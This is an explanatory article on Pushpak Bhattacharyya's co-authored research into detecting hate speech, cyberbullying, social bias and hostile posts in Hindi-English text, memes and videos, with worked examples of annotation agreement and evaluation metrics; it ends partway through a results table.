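# Pushpak Bhattacharyya's research on detecting hate speech, offensive content and misinformation

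## Who did this research and how such detectors are tested

Pushpak Bhattacharyya (1962 – 5 October 2025) was an Indian computer scientist who worked on natural language processing, the part of computing that deals with human language. He taught at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, where he led the research group at the Center for Indian Language Technology, and was also director of IIT Patna from 2015 to 2021. From 2018 he and his co-authors published a series of papers on detecting hate speech (language that attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, caste or gender), bullying, toxic language and false claims, much of it in Hindi or a mix of Hindi and English. These papers were a small part of his output. The bibliography site CSAuthors, on its page *Pushpak Bhattacharyya*, lists at least 729 papers between 1993 and 2025, and only about a dozen of the roughly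 150 entries for the last three of those years concern abuse, hate or false claims. The total of 729 is a little high because the site often counts a preprint and the published version of the same paper separately. Another bibliography, dblp, listed 522 conference papers and 100 journal articles under *Pushpak Bhattacharyya* by early 2025.

His obituaries leave out this work. *Prof Pushpak Bhattacharyya*, from the Indian National Academy of Engineering (INAE), lists automatic sarcasm detection first among his contributions, followed by multilingual computing and translation between Indian languages. In *In Memory of Professor Pushpak Bhattacharyya*, the Association for Computational Linguistics remembered its former president for translation and computational semantics. IIT Bombay's *In Memoriam* has much the same list.

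He does not seem to have given an interview or lecture on hate speech or false news either. When a ministry appointed him to chair a committee on language standards, he talked to a reporter for Analytics India Magazine's *Prof Pushpak Bhattacharyya appointed as the chairman of the National Committee* about emotion in text, which he had studied since his master's degree, and about building models for one language, one task and one domain at a time. IIT Madras' *Sarcasm Detection* announces a lecture he gave on sarcasm, and *Previous Talks*, from the Delhi laboratory LCS2, lists one on explainable AI. Readers therefore have to infer his position on online abuse from papers he co-wrote. This requires some caution because his name usually comes last or close to last, where supervisors are listed in this field, and the first author will normally have done most of the work.

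Three groups of co-authors produced these papers. In Bombay, Bhattacharyya worked directly with his own students, such as Nihar Sahoo, who led papers on social bias and on written replies to hate speech. In Patna, Soumitra Ghosh led work on English hate speech and on aggression with the professor Asif Ekbal, while Krishanu Maity and Prince Jha led the papers on bullying, memes and videos with the professor Sriparna Saha. Both Patna groups belong to one laboratory, the AI-NLP-ML Group. According to the laboratory, it began in June 2015 under Bhattacharyya's leadership, with Ekbal and Saha as supporting faculty, and has around 45 members.

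His older interests carried over into the Patna work. Saha has lectured on detecting hate speech in memes with sentiment, emotion and sarcasm as helper tasks, according to TIUWB ACM Student Chapter's *ACM Student Chapter Eminent Speaker Program*. Researchers call such a system a multitask model and train it on several labels at once, such as bullying and sentiment, hoping that training on one will improve results on the other.

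The Patna laboratory also tried to make a product, a browser extension called HELIOS. Sachdeva (2022), in *IIT Patna CSE team working on curbing hate speech online*, described it as meant to scan a page for hate speech and rewrite offensive passages as inoffensive ones. Ekbal led the Patna side, with partners at IIIT Delhi and the University of Texas at Austin, and the IT company Wipro contributed 4.2 million rupees over three years. In May 2022 HELIOS was a prototype that handled only tweets, and the team was developing it for Hindi and English. The laboratory's website still lists it as ongoing, alongside a centre funded by India's home ministry for preventing cybercrime against women and children.

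### Why Hindi-English posts are hard to classify

Many Indians write online in code-mixed text, which combines two languages. Here that mostly means Hindi and English, often with the Hindi in Roman letters and not in Devanagari, its usual script. Shankar, Jyothi and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *CoSTA*, a paper on translating mixed speech, call the habit "widely prevalent" in multilingual societies like India and the datasets for it limited. Here is an invented and harmless example:

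> Kal hum thode late the, but the second half was amazing, bahut maza aaya.

It means "We were a little late yesterday, but the second half was amazing, we had great fun." The writer starts in Hindi, borrows the English word "late", switches to English at "but" and returns to Hindi at "bahut". The spelling "the" represents two unrelated words, the Hindi थे ("were") in "late the" and the English article in "the second half". A program that looks up each word separately cannot distinguish them, so it must also use the neighbouring words.

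Romanised Hindi has no spelling standard that people follow. The word *bahut* ("very", "a lot") also appears as *bohot*, *bahot* and *bht*; *maza* ("fun") as *mazaa* and *mza*; *thode* as *thodey*; and *aaya* as *aya*. These variants alone give 48 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 2) to write a sentence containing all four words, not counting typos. In Devanagari, each word has one normal spelling. The variation matters because modern language models split words into fragments that were common in their training text. They split *bht* differently from *bahut*, so what a model has learned about one spelling carries over only partly to the other. The spelling of slurs varies too, and writers may vary it on purpose to get past a filter.

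A detector trained on English will therefore miss half of such a post, and one trained on newspaper Hindi may have seen very little Hindi in Roman letters during training. Translating everything into English first might help, but the translation may lose insults that depend on caste or local politics. In *BhashaSutra*, an April 2026 survey of language resources for India, Kumar, Raj and Sriparna Saha judge that researchers still have not dealt adequately with code-mixing, romanisation and spelling variation, even in basic tasks such as splitting text into words. They want the field to stop treating mixed text as noise.

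### Collecting and labelling posts

A detector learns from posts that people have already labeled. Researchers usually begin by searching a platform for particular hashtags, names or abusive words and downloading the matching posts, because a random sample would contain too little hate to learn from. They remove duplicates and posts in other languages, write guidelines that define each label, and test the guidelines on a small batch. Then two or three annotators label every post without seeing each other's answers, and a majority vote or a senior annotator settles disagreements. Finally, the researchers divide the posts into a large set for training, a smaller set for tuning, and a test set that they withhold until the end.

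Many problems can arise before training starts. If posts were collected by searching for slurs, the detector may learn just the slurs and miss hatred expressed in polite words. The labelling guidelines have to separate hate speech from offensive content, meaning insulting or vulgar material whether or not it attacks a group, and that line differs between datasets. Ekbal told Sachdeva that the definition of hate depends on the country, the language and other factors. Two detectors trained on different datasets may well disagree about a post because the datasets' makers defined hate speech differently.

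Annotator agreement is the standard check on the labels. It measures how often people who label the same item choose the same label, corrected for chance, and the correction matters more than one might expect. Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 posts. Each marks 100 as hateful, and 70 of those are the same posts. They agree on these 70 and on the 870 that neither of them marked, which makes 94%. But most posts are harmless, so two people who each marked 100 posts at random would already agree on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 for hateful, plus 0.9 × 0.9 for harmless). Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two annotators, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

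(0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, is used for three or more annotators. Values above 0.6 are often called "substantial" agreement, but that cut-off is only a convention.

Kappa measures how consistently annotators label posts, so a high kappa doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. Three students from similar families may all agree that a joke about caste is harmless, while the people it is about may disagree. A low kappa makes the detector's scores harder to interpret, because some of its "errors" will be posts on which the annotators were split.

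Kumar and colleagues cover more than 200 datasets for Indian languages. Their hate speech list includes Hindi, Hindi-English, Bengali, Marathi, Assamese, Odia and Telugu, with separate collections on caste and on elections. Their misinformation list includes Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam, Urdu and romanised Manipuri. The larger languages have several datasets each, while most dialects and tribal languages have little data. Many datasets come with few details about how the annotators were trained or how well they agreed.

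### What the scores mean

In an invented test set of 1,000 posts, 100 are hateful. A detector flags 120 posts, 80 of which are hateful. It has raised 40 false alarms, missed 20 hateful posts and correctly left the other 860 unflagged.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful: 80 out of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector caught: 80 out of 100, or 0.80. One can buy either at the expense of the other. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags only the single most blatant post will probably have perfect precision. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

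F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Accuracy, the share of all posts that the detector got right, is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. That looks much better than 0.73 because it counts the 860 harmless posts, most of which were easy to classify.

The harmless class also has an F1 score. The detector did not flag 880 posts, of which 860 were harmless, and there were 900 harmless posts in all, so the score is 0.97. Researchers can average the two classes' scores in two ways. Macro F1 counts the classes equally, so the average of 0.73 and 0.97 is 0.85. Weighted F1 counts each class by its size, so the harmless class gets nine tenths of the weight and the average is 0.94.

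A worse detector might flag only 50 of the same posts, 40 of them correctly, and a useless one would flag none.

| Detector | Hateful posts missed | False alarms | F1 on hate | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 100 | 40 | 0.73 | 94% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Timid | 60 of 100 | 10 | 0.53 | 93% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Useless | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.85 |

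The timid detector misses three times as much hate as the original, but its weighted F1 is only 0.02 lower. The useless one still gets 0.85. So if a paper reports only a weighted F1 of, say, 0.90 on a lopsided test set, readers learn very little about how much hate the detector misses. Macro F1 is more informative, and F1 or recall on the hateful class alone is even more so. The problem mostly goes away when the classes are about equal in size, so any score should be reported with the make-up of its test set.

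Kumar and colleagues complain that overall scores also mask differences between languages, scripts and dialects, and they ask for separate results on code-mixed text. If a test set held few romanised posts, a detector could do badly on them and still get a high overall score by doing very well on Devanagari posts.

A detector can also do worse on a real platform than on a test set because hate is rarer there. Ekbal put it at two to three percent of posts, much lower than the ten percent in the invented test set. He gave no source, and the true figure must depend a good deal on the platform and the definition. Suppose the hateful share falls to 2.5%, while the original detector keeps its recall of 0.80 and still flags 40 in every 900 harmless posts. In 1,000 posts it now catches 20 of 25 hateful ones and raises about 43 false alarms. Precision drops from 0.67 to 0.32, and F1 on hate from 0.73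 to 0.45. About two out of three people whose posts are flagged have done nothing wrong, even though the detector itself is unchanged.

For the same reason, scores from two different datasets are weak evidence of which detector is better. A shared task allows a fairer comparison. It is a public contest in which teams train their systems on the same data and the organisers rank them on the same hidden test set.

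## Hate speech in text: Hindi posts, biased comments and written replies

Bhattacharyya's group took part in HASOC (Hate Speech and Offensive Content Identification) in 2019 and 2020. This series of shared tasks has run since 2019 and has produced data for several languages that had little (Raihan, Ghosh and Modha, 2024). In January 2021 the group entered CONSTRAINT, a contest on hostile posts in Hindi.

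### Hostile posts in Hindi

Other researchers built the contest's data. Bhardwaj, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Hostility Detection Dataset in Hindi*, collected 8,192 posts in Devanagari from Twitter, Facebook, WhatsApp and other platforms and marked 3,834 of them as hostile. They worked at IIIT Delhi, IIT Patna and Wipro, three of the partners in the HELIOS browser extension, and Ekbal was one of them. A hostile post could have any of four labels:

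- *fake* (1,638 posts): a claim that somebody has checked and found untrue, with clickbait and satire thrown in
- *hate* (1,132): an attack on a group over its religion, ethnicity, region or the like, meant to spread hatred or encourage violence
- *offensive* (1,071): rude or vulgar language that insults a person or a group
- *defamation* (810): false information that publicly ruins the reputation of a person or group

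These add up to 4,651 labels, 817 more than there are hostile posts, because many posts have two or three.

*Divide and Conquer* (2021), by Varad Bhatnagar, Bhattacharyya and their co-authors, describes their entry, which first decides whether a post is hostile. It then uses a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of the four labels, so a post can receive several. Some of the classifiers use BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that turns a sentence into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, and others use older statistical methods. The entry came second of 45 teams at telling hostile posts from harmless ones, with an F1 score of 0.9709. Its scores on the four kinds of hostility were much lower, as were those of two strong rivals, described in *Hostility Detection in Hindi leveraging Pre-Trained Language Models* (Kamal, Kumar and Vaidhya, 2021) and *Walk in Wild* (Shekhar,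 Bagla and colleagues, 2021).

| F1 on the test set | Hostile or harmless | Fake | Offensive | Hate | Defamation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Divide and Conquer* | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Kamal and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, best entry on the four kinds | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

If one weights the four kinds by their size, *Divide and Conquer* gets about 0.61, slightly behind Kamal and colleagues' 0.625.

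The way Bhardwaj and colleagues gathered the posts probably explains much of the high scores in the first column. They took most of the harmless posts from trusted sources such as BBC Hindi, and only about 600 of the 4,358 from ordinary users with few followers. For the hostile posts, they searched for swear words and went through the timelines of people who often posted hate. A model could therefore do well just by telling Hindi news writing from everything else. One of many clues was punctuation, which was 32% more common in the harmless posts. *Coarse and Fine-Grained Hostility Detection in Hindi Posts* (2021), on another entry, reports that politicians' names such as Modi and Rahul were much more typical of the hostile posts. On a real platform, a model would not score 0.97, because most harmless posts come from ordinary people, who also mention Modi and use less punctuation.

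There are fewer such shortcuts for telling the kinds of hostility apart. The definitions overlap, since defamation is a false claim about somebody and a vulgar insult to a religious group is both offensive and hateful. Shekhar and colleagues blame the small classes, and defamation had only 564 training posts, compared with 1,144 for fake. But class size can't fully explain the difficulty, because hate had slightly more training posts than offensive and all three teams scored lower on hate. *Coarse and Fine-Grained Hostility Detection in Hindi Posts* suggests that hate posts are too similar in meaning to the other hostile ones.

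The good score on fake posts does not show that the model can judge whether a claim is true. Bhardwaj and colleagues found these posts with keyword lists drawn from stories that fact-checkers had already debunked, so a model can learn to recognise the stories instead. Kamal and colleagues admit that their model cannot check claims against outside knowledge.

They also found labels they could not make sense of. The annotators had marked one post as offensive, though it only urges people to speak up now or regret it later. The model also predicted "offensive", which counts as correct but suggests that it had learned a quirk of the annotators. *Divide and Conquer* also discusses annotator bias in its error analysis. Bhardwaj and colleagues published no figure for annotator agreement, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between 0.5 and 1 is due to the models.

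Bhatnagar, Kumar and Bhattacharyya (2022) followed up with *Investigating Hostile Post Detection in Hindi*, a long experimental comparison in the journal *Neurocomputing*. They tested different text representations, input data and model designs, including multitask models. Their stated aim is a filter that governments and organisations could use to handle hostile content at scale. They name ambiguous language, too little training data and the need for local context as obstacles.

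Other researchers have continued to work on the task. In *HostileNet*, Bhardwaj, Sundriyal and colleagues, including several of the dataset's makers, later proposed a single model for all four labels that also uses word lists, emoticons and hashtags. Researchers also still combine multiple classifiers. *Ensemble-Based Hostile Post Detection in Hindi Using Multilingual Pretrained Models* (2026) tests three ways of doing this, with language models newer than the BERT of 2018.

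### Bullying tweets with the reasons marked

A moderator who sees only the label "hostile" can't check the reasons for it. Krishanu Maity and Prince Jha, working with Saha and Bhattacharyya, wanted a detector that also identifies the words that led to its decision. In *Explain Thyself Bully*, Maity, Jha and colleagues (2024) cite the "right to explanation" in European data protection law as a motive, and expect social media sites to use such systems for monitoring.

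The BullyExplain dataset builds on 6,084 code-mixed tweets that already had labels for bullying and sentiment. Three students fluent in both languages went through the 3,050 bullying tweets, marking every word that justified the label and choosing one of seven targets for each tweet. They had first practised on 300 tweets in three rounds, with doctoral researchers correcting them after each round. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.74 for the marked words and 0.71 for the targets.

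The dataset contains less hate speech than one might expect. About a third of the bullying tweets (1,067) attack somebody's relatives or friends, while 500 in total target religion, gender or community. The average tweet has 23 words, of which the students marked five. The three most common marked words, *maa* ("mother") and two swear words, appear in a third of the bullying tweets, so a simple word list would catch many of them.

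The labels are also looser than the researchers' own definition of cyberbullying, which requires repetition, intent to harm and an imbalance of power. A single tweet can't show any of these. In one published example labelled as bullying, a woman recounts that a friend called her fat and how she replied.

Their first model, mExCB, is a multitask model built on BERT that predicts the label, the marked words and the sentiment together. It got 83.31% of the bullying labels right, compared with 80.18% for BERT trained on those labels alone. Accuracy fell to 81.95% without the marked words, and to 82.24% when the target was added as a fourth task. Every model wrongly flagged a tweet defending a player, possibly a cricketer, against a person who had sworn at him. The tweet says, roughly, that the man you are calling this name got us to the semi-final, and the models flagged it because it quoted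 the swear word.

For Maity, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *GenEx*, label and explanation are a single piece of text that the model writes. It handles a tweet in four steps:

1. A translation program turns the tweet into English, because the next program was made for English.
2. That program, COMET, has learned from a large collection of everyday cause-and-effect statements. It guesses what the writer intended and what effect the tweet will have.
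3. GenEx attaches these guesses to the original tweet and passes the whole to mBART, a language model trained on 50 languages.
4. mBART writes out the marked words, then the verdict on bullying, then target and sentiment, with special characters in between so that a program can separate them again.

mBART generates text from left to right, so its decision can depend on the words it has just picked out. This ties the explanation to the decision more closely than if a second program had added the explanation afterwards, but it doesn't prove that those words caused the decision.

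In training, the model first learns to reproduce the annotators' answers. A second stage then rewards it for overlap with them, using BLEU, a score of shared word sequences that researchers devised for machine translation:

reward = BLEU(sampled answer, correct answer) − BLEU(default answer, correct answer)

The sampled answer includes some random choices, while the default answer uses the most likely word each time. If the sampled answer is better, the model becomes more likely to produce it again.

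GenEx labelled 83.59% of the tweets correctly. That is 0.28 points better than mExCB, which is next to nothing for so much extra machinery. The explanations improved more. A measure called Jaccard similarity divides the words that both model and annotators marked by the words that either marked. If each marks five words and four are the same, it is 4/6, or 0.67. GenEx averaged 0.65 and BERT 0.55 in the same experiments. But mBART without the guesses or the rewards already reached 0.62, so most of that gain came from letting a language model write the answer. (The older paper has lower figures for explanations, but its BERT baseline is lower too, so the two sets don't compare.)

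Maity and colleagues concede that GenEx explains only by pointing to words, ignores images and was not built for indirect hate. The last limitation is serious because moderators need the least help with open swearing. According to their acknowledgements, both papers had support from India's home ministry, so the police are at least as plausible a user as the platforms.

*Cyberbullying Detection in Hinglish Text Using MURIL and Explainable AI* (2025) uses BullyExplain as one of six test datasets. Another of the six, BullySentemo, also has 6,084 entries, split 50.13% to 49.87%, the same proportions as the bullying and harmless tweets in BullyExplain. The two datasets very probably contain the same tweets, in which case good results on both should count as one result. *StereoHate* extends the approach to Hindi with a similar model that explains hateful posts by the stereotype behind them.

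### Biased comments in English

Two of the datasets are in English. In *SEHC*, Ghosh, Ekbal and colleagues (2023) labelled tweets as hate or not hate across subjects such as politics, terrorism, natural disasters and drug trafficking, and combined existing models into a baseline. These subjects would be at least as relevant to a security agency as to a platform's moderators.

The second, ToxicBias, deals with prejudice. In *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets*, Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya (2022) give "All Asian people are bad drivers" as a sentence that is biased but not hateful. They started with about two million comments that Google's Jigsaw unit had released for a contest on toxic (rude, abusive or hateful) content. They call these Wikipedia comments, but the dataset they cite is Civil Comments, which comes from news sites. They kept only comments that scored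 at least 0.5 for attacking an identity, and ended up with 5,409.

Two annotators decided whether each comment was biased. For each biased comment, they recorded a category, the group targeted and the stereotype in a few words, such as "muslims are violent". The categories are race (2,202 comments), religion (1,573), LGBTQ (576), gender (358) and politics (218), and some comments have more than one category. Cohen's kappa was 0.64 on the first 2,500 comments, and an expert settled the disagreements. Both annotators were Asian men aged 23 to 26, and the expert was an Asian woman with a postgraduate degree in sociology.

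Some of their rules are debatable. They count a comment that quotes a politician's slur as biased, on the ground that repeating the slur does the same harm. A detector trained on these labels is therefore likely to flag people who quote a slur to object to it. They also count crude mockery of Donald Trump as political bias because he represents a party.

Four fifths of the comments are biased, so accuracy is a nearly useless measure here. One simple baseline had 84% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.46, about what a program would get by labelling every comment biased. The best BERT model had a macro F1 of 0.64. Related models wrongly found religious bias in "Quran is a holy book", gender bias in a question about men's sizes and racial bias in a remark about black holes. Because 87% of the comments that mention Muslims are biased, the models had learned to treat the mention of a group as evidence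 of bias.

Sahoo and colleagues tried to correct this with counter-narratives, which are written replies that answer hate speech with facts, argument or empathy. They added 7,219 of these from two existing collections, CONAN and Multi-target CONAN, to the training data as unbiased examples. The training data then included thousands of friendly sentences about Muslims, Jews, women, Black people and gay people. Macro F1 rose to 0.86, and the sentence about the Quran was classified as harmless.

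They also measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random biased comment above a random neutral one. Random guessing would score 0.5. AUC rose from 0.48 to 0.86 for comments mentioning Black people, and from 0.47 to 0.91 for those mentioning Jews.

The real improvement may be smaller than reported. If four-fifths of the comments in a test set are biased, a detector with the reported 88% accuracy cannot have a macro F1 above about 0.85. So the researchers probably tested the retrained model on a more even mix that included counter-narratives, which are civil replies that any model can distinguish from abuse. The corrected examples still suggest that the method works somewhat.

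Accenture Labs funded the project, which the researchers hope will help with automatic flagging. They list its limits: few comments, no context about who wrote them, only English, only five kinds of bias and a Western outlook. Caste isn't among the five, which is a large gap for Indian users. Sahoo's next dataset was about hate speech in India.

### Written replies to hate speech

ToxicBias used counter-narratives only as training material. *IndicCONAN* (Sahoo, Beria and Bhattacharyya, 2024) aims to produce them for answering hate speech without deleting anything. Its dataset has over 2,500 counter-narratives in Hindi and as many in Indian English.

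A language model drafted replies to hateful statements, annotators checked and edited the drafts, and the edited replies were added to the training data for the next round. The drafts should need less editing with each round, which makes the method cheaper than having people write everything. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) reports that the team also used machine translation, with people checking grammar and cultural fit. The same survey lists replies that state facts, warn of consequences, denounce the statement, point out a contradiction, ask a question back or respond with something positive. A user can tell the finished system which type to write.

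| Average score | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| Toxicity | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Diversity | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N words or word fragments it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before it))

A value of 3.85 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among about four equally likely words. This indicates fluent text, but clichés also score well because they are predictable. The toxicity score shows that the replies are polite, but a polite reply may not address the hate speech. The diversity score is meant to detect a system that gives everybody the same answer, and 0.08 looks low, though how low depends on the formula.

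None of the three measures involves a reader. A reply could score well on all of them and leave the hateful poster unmoved, or annoy him into posting more. The scores would also miss whether it comforted the people under attack or swayed someone else reading. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity say that automatic measures underestimate persuasiveness and cultural fit, and that collections of this kind are small, fragmented and culturally uneven. IndicCONAN is not the only such collection. In *Low-Resource Counterspeech Generation for Indic Languages*, Das, Pandey and colleagues gathered 2,602 pairs of abusive messages and replies in Hindi and 2,460 in Bengali. The survey reports that their models did better when trained in one language than when transferring from another, which supports collecting replies in Hindi.

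Measuring how replies affect people would require an experiment that shows the replies to randomly chosen users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in India, but it tested a different remedy, replacing personalised feeds with randomly picked posts. Kalra, an economist at Brown University, worked with a platform similar to TikTok that has about 200 million users. For a month, 2 million of them saw the random posts while 6 million others kept their normal feed. She counted a post as toxic if the platform classed it as political and an automatic detector from Google flagged it as abusive, so her experiment also relied on a classifier like those above.

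Users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, but they also spent 35% less time on the platform, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily. The heaviest consumers of toxic posts saw about half as many as before, while people who had seen few now saw slightly more (13 a month, up from 10). Sharing of toxic posts fell by less than viewing, 20%, because users became more likely to share the ones they saw. The heaviest consumers cut back the most and reported spending more time on other apps. A survey afterwards, large enough to detect a shift of five percentage points, found the same political attitudes in both groups.

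If a month of different posts did not change attitudes, one polite reply under a hateful post seems unlikely to change the poster's mind, though counter-narratives might work better than a random feed because they offer arguments. The stronger case for IndicCONAN is probably its potential effect on other people reading the thread, but Kalra's experiment provides little evidence about them.

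## Abuse in Hindi-English memes and videos

A meme is an image with a short text on it, and it can be cruel even if neither part is. In an invented example, the caption "Guess who finished the laddoos?" is printed on a school photo of a fat boy. The caption and the photo are harmless separately, but together they make fun of him. The same caption is harmless on a photo of a guilty-looking puppy. A detector that processes only text will give both memes the same score.

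According to *Hate-CLIPper* (2022), the organisers of the Hateful Memes Challenge, a 2020 contest, turned hateful memes into harmless ones by changing only the image or only the text. To tell the two apart, a system has to be multimodal, meaning it combines text with images, sound or video.

*All-in-One* (Chauhan, S R and colleagues, 2020), which Bhattacharyya co-wrote, describes a single model trained to recognise humour, sarcasm, offensiveness, motivational content and sentiment in memes. The Patna group then studied bullying in memes with code-mixed captions.

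### Detecting bullying memes

Maity, Jha and colleagues (2022) introduced MultiBully, a collection of 5,854 memes from Twitter and Reddit, in *A Multitask Framework for Sentiment, Emotion and Sarcasm aware Cyberbullying Detection*. They labelled 3,222 memes as bullying and the other 2,632 as harmless, and added labels for sentiment, emotion and sarcasm. They used Google's text-recognition software to extract the captions. Their two models are multitask, like those for tweets.

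A July 2026 paper shows that these memes are still hard for models. In *HCIG*, Verma, Meel and Vishwakarma (2026) dropped 61 memes with missing or unreadable images and trained five models on the rest. Three were simple: one used only the text, one used only the image, and one joined the two just before the decision. The last row of the table is calculated from the make-up of the dataset, for comparison.

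| Model | Accuracy | F1 on bullying | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simple models | 64–65% | 0.68–0.70 | 0.63–0.64 |
| GCCN | 69% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| HCIG | 70% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Calling every meme bullying | 55% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The three simple models are within half a point of each other on accuracy, so joining text and image only at the last step gained almost nothing. The two new models, GCCN and HCIG, compare parts of the text and image in more detail. GCCN divides the image into small squares, compares each square with each word fragment, and computes a contradiction score from the ten pairs that differ most. HCIG checks for mismatches at three levels: single fragments, groups of three, and the whole text against the whole image. The more detailed comparison raises accuracy by about five points.

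Both models come from research on sarcasm, which often depends on a mismatch between text and image, as when somebody writes "what a beautiful day" over a photo of a flooded street. Bullying doesn't need a mismatch, and in the laddoo example the caption fits the photo well. Verma and colleagues raise this doubt themselves, and one of their experiments supports it. When they trained both models on sarcastic tweets with images before training them on MultiBully, accuracy fell to 68% for one and 66% for the other. This shows that a model can't simply learn sarcasm from other data and apply it to bullying memes, but it doesn't refute the idea behind MultiBully, where the sarcasm labels belong to the same memes.

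The scores are probably lower than they need to be, because the text models in these experiments, BERT and RoBERTa, were trained on English, and many of the captions contain Hindi in Roman letters. Still, other recent results on Indian memes are no better. In the HASOC (2025) shared task on hateful and offensive memes in Bengali, Hindi, Gujarati and Bodo, the team that came first in three of the four tracks had macro F1 scores of at most 0.675. A detector that is wrong about three memes in ten could help a moderator decide what to look at first, but it is too inaccurate for a platform to let it delete memes.

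### Marking the words and the part of the picture

*Meme-ingful Analysis* (Jha, Maity and colleagues, 2024) extended BullyExplain's approach from tweets to memes. Three students went through the 3,222 bullying memes, marked the words that justified the label, and then outlined the part of the picture that supported those words. One meme reads "Girls be named Naina and then have eyes that don't work". *Naina* is a girl's name and also a Hindi word for eyes, so the joke is on a girl with poor eyesight.

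Agreement on the words (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.72. For the pictures, a second annotator outlined the same meme, and the researchers compared the two outlines with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of outline A + area of outline B)

If it was above 0.5, they kept the first outline; otherwise, an expert drew a new one. This rule is lenient because two outlines of the same size pass if they share just over half their area.

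The model has a text half and a picture half with a connection between them:

1. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions, turns the picture and the caption into 512 numbers each.
2. Two gates use these numbers to control how much information about the picture reaches the text half, and how much about the caption reaches the picture half. The gates are there because a word like "the" corresponds to nothing in a picture, while a facial expression may have no counterpart in the caption.
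3. The text half, built on the language model BART, writes out the words that explain the bullying.
4. The picture half decides for every pixel whether it belongs to the evidence.

The students marked a large share of each meme, on average 6.8 of 14.1 words and 35% of the picture, which makes a high overlap score easier to reach. The best model scored 0.64 on ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap between its words and the students'. Copying the entire caption would score about 0.65, assuming the usual F1 version of ROUGE. On BLEU-1, roughly the share of the model's words that the students had also marked, the model scored 0.63, against 0.48 for copying everything. So the model does select words, but its selection is less impressive than the ROUGE score suggests.

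The best Dice score for the pictures was 0.69. Marking the whole picture would score about 0.5, and the standard image models that Jha and colleagues used for comparison scored only 0.39 to 0.42, so they were weak baselines. Most of the improvement came from CLIP, since the picture half of the model reached 0.66 without the caption. Training both halves together added the rest. But the jointly trained model did slightly worse than the picture half alone (0.61 against 0.63) on a measure that also counts areas correctly left unmarked, so the claim that the two kinds of explanation help each other depends partly on the choice of measure.

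Human raters gave the best models 4.59 out of 5 for the relevance of the words and 4.37 for that of the image regions, but the researchers called the visual explanations "still not convincing". They also say that the model tends to favour the centre of an image and can miss evidence in the corners, and that marking words can't explain an unstated stereotype.

The researchers present the work as a response to the European "right to explanation" and to the volume of memes, which is too large for human moderators. Every meme in the dataset is a bullying meme, so the model was not tested on telling bullying memes from harmless ones, and a separate detector would have to find them before the model could serve either purpose. If that detector wrongly flagged a harmless meme, the model would presumably still mark some words and part of the picture, which would make the mistake look better founded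 than it was. The researchers tested the model only on stored memes.

### Toxic speech in videos

Videos add tone of voice, gesture and movement. Maity, Poornash and colleagues (2024) define toxic speech in *ToxVidLM* as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive somebody out of a discussion. They searched YouTube for Indian web series and Hindi "roast" videos, in which people insult others for entertainment. They kept 931 videos that mixed Hindi and English, cut them into 4,021 utterances, and corrected an automatic transcript by hand. The average utterance has nine words and lasts nine seconds, and about two thirds of its words are Hindi.

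Three students labelled each utterance for toxicity (1,697 toxic, 2,324 not), severity on a scale from 0 to 2, and sentiment. Their agreement was 0.74, 0.64 and 0.67 respectively. Much of the toxic speech comes from actors following a script or performers playing to an audience, so it may sound different from that of a person threatening a neighbour on camera.

ToxVidLM processes an utterance in three modules.

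The encoder module uses three existing models to turn the utterance into lists of numbers. VideoMAE processes 16 video frames, Whisper processes the audio, and HingRoBERTa, which was trained on Hindi-English text in Roman letters, processes the transcript.

**Cross-modal synchronization module.** The three models learned separately, so their numbers don't mean the same things. The module first shortens the picture and sound sequences to a common length and converts them to the format of the text. Then it relates them to the words with an operation called cross-attention:

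attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q holds the picture (or the sound), K and V both hold the words, and d is the length of each list in K. QKᵀ measures how well each moment of the video matches each word, and the softmax turns these matches into weights that add up to 1. The result is a weighted mix of the words. So, as the formula stands, picture and sound never reach the next step directly. They only determine which words get more weight. A final gate merges the two results:

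joint = α × sound + (1 − α) × picture

The model learns to set α, which lies between 0 and 1 and can vary from one position to the next.

The multitask module appends the merged sequence to the transcript, with a separator between them, and feeds the result to HingRoBERTa. Three small output layers then predict toxicity, severity and sentiment. During training, the model minimises a weighted sum of the three errors and also learns the weights.

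The table shows weighted F1 for toxicity, in percent. It is less misleading here than on test sets where one class dominates, since 42% of the utterances are toxic. The baseline only joins the encoders' outputs.

| Input | Baseline | ToxVidLM, toxicity only | ToxVidLM, all three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 68.67 | | |
| Sound | 76.18 | | |
| Text | 86.98 | | |
| Picture and sound | 79.23 | | |
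| Text and picture | 87.11 | 91.11 | 93.51 |
| Text and sound | 87.26 | 92.64 | 93.88 |
| All three | 88.09 | 93.85 | 94.35 |

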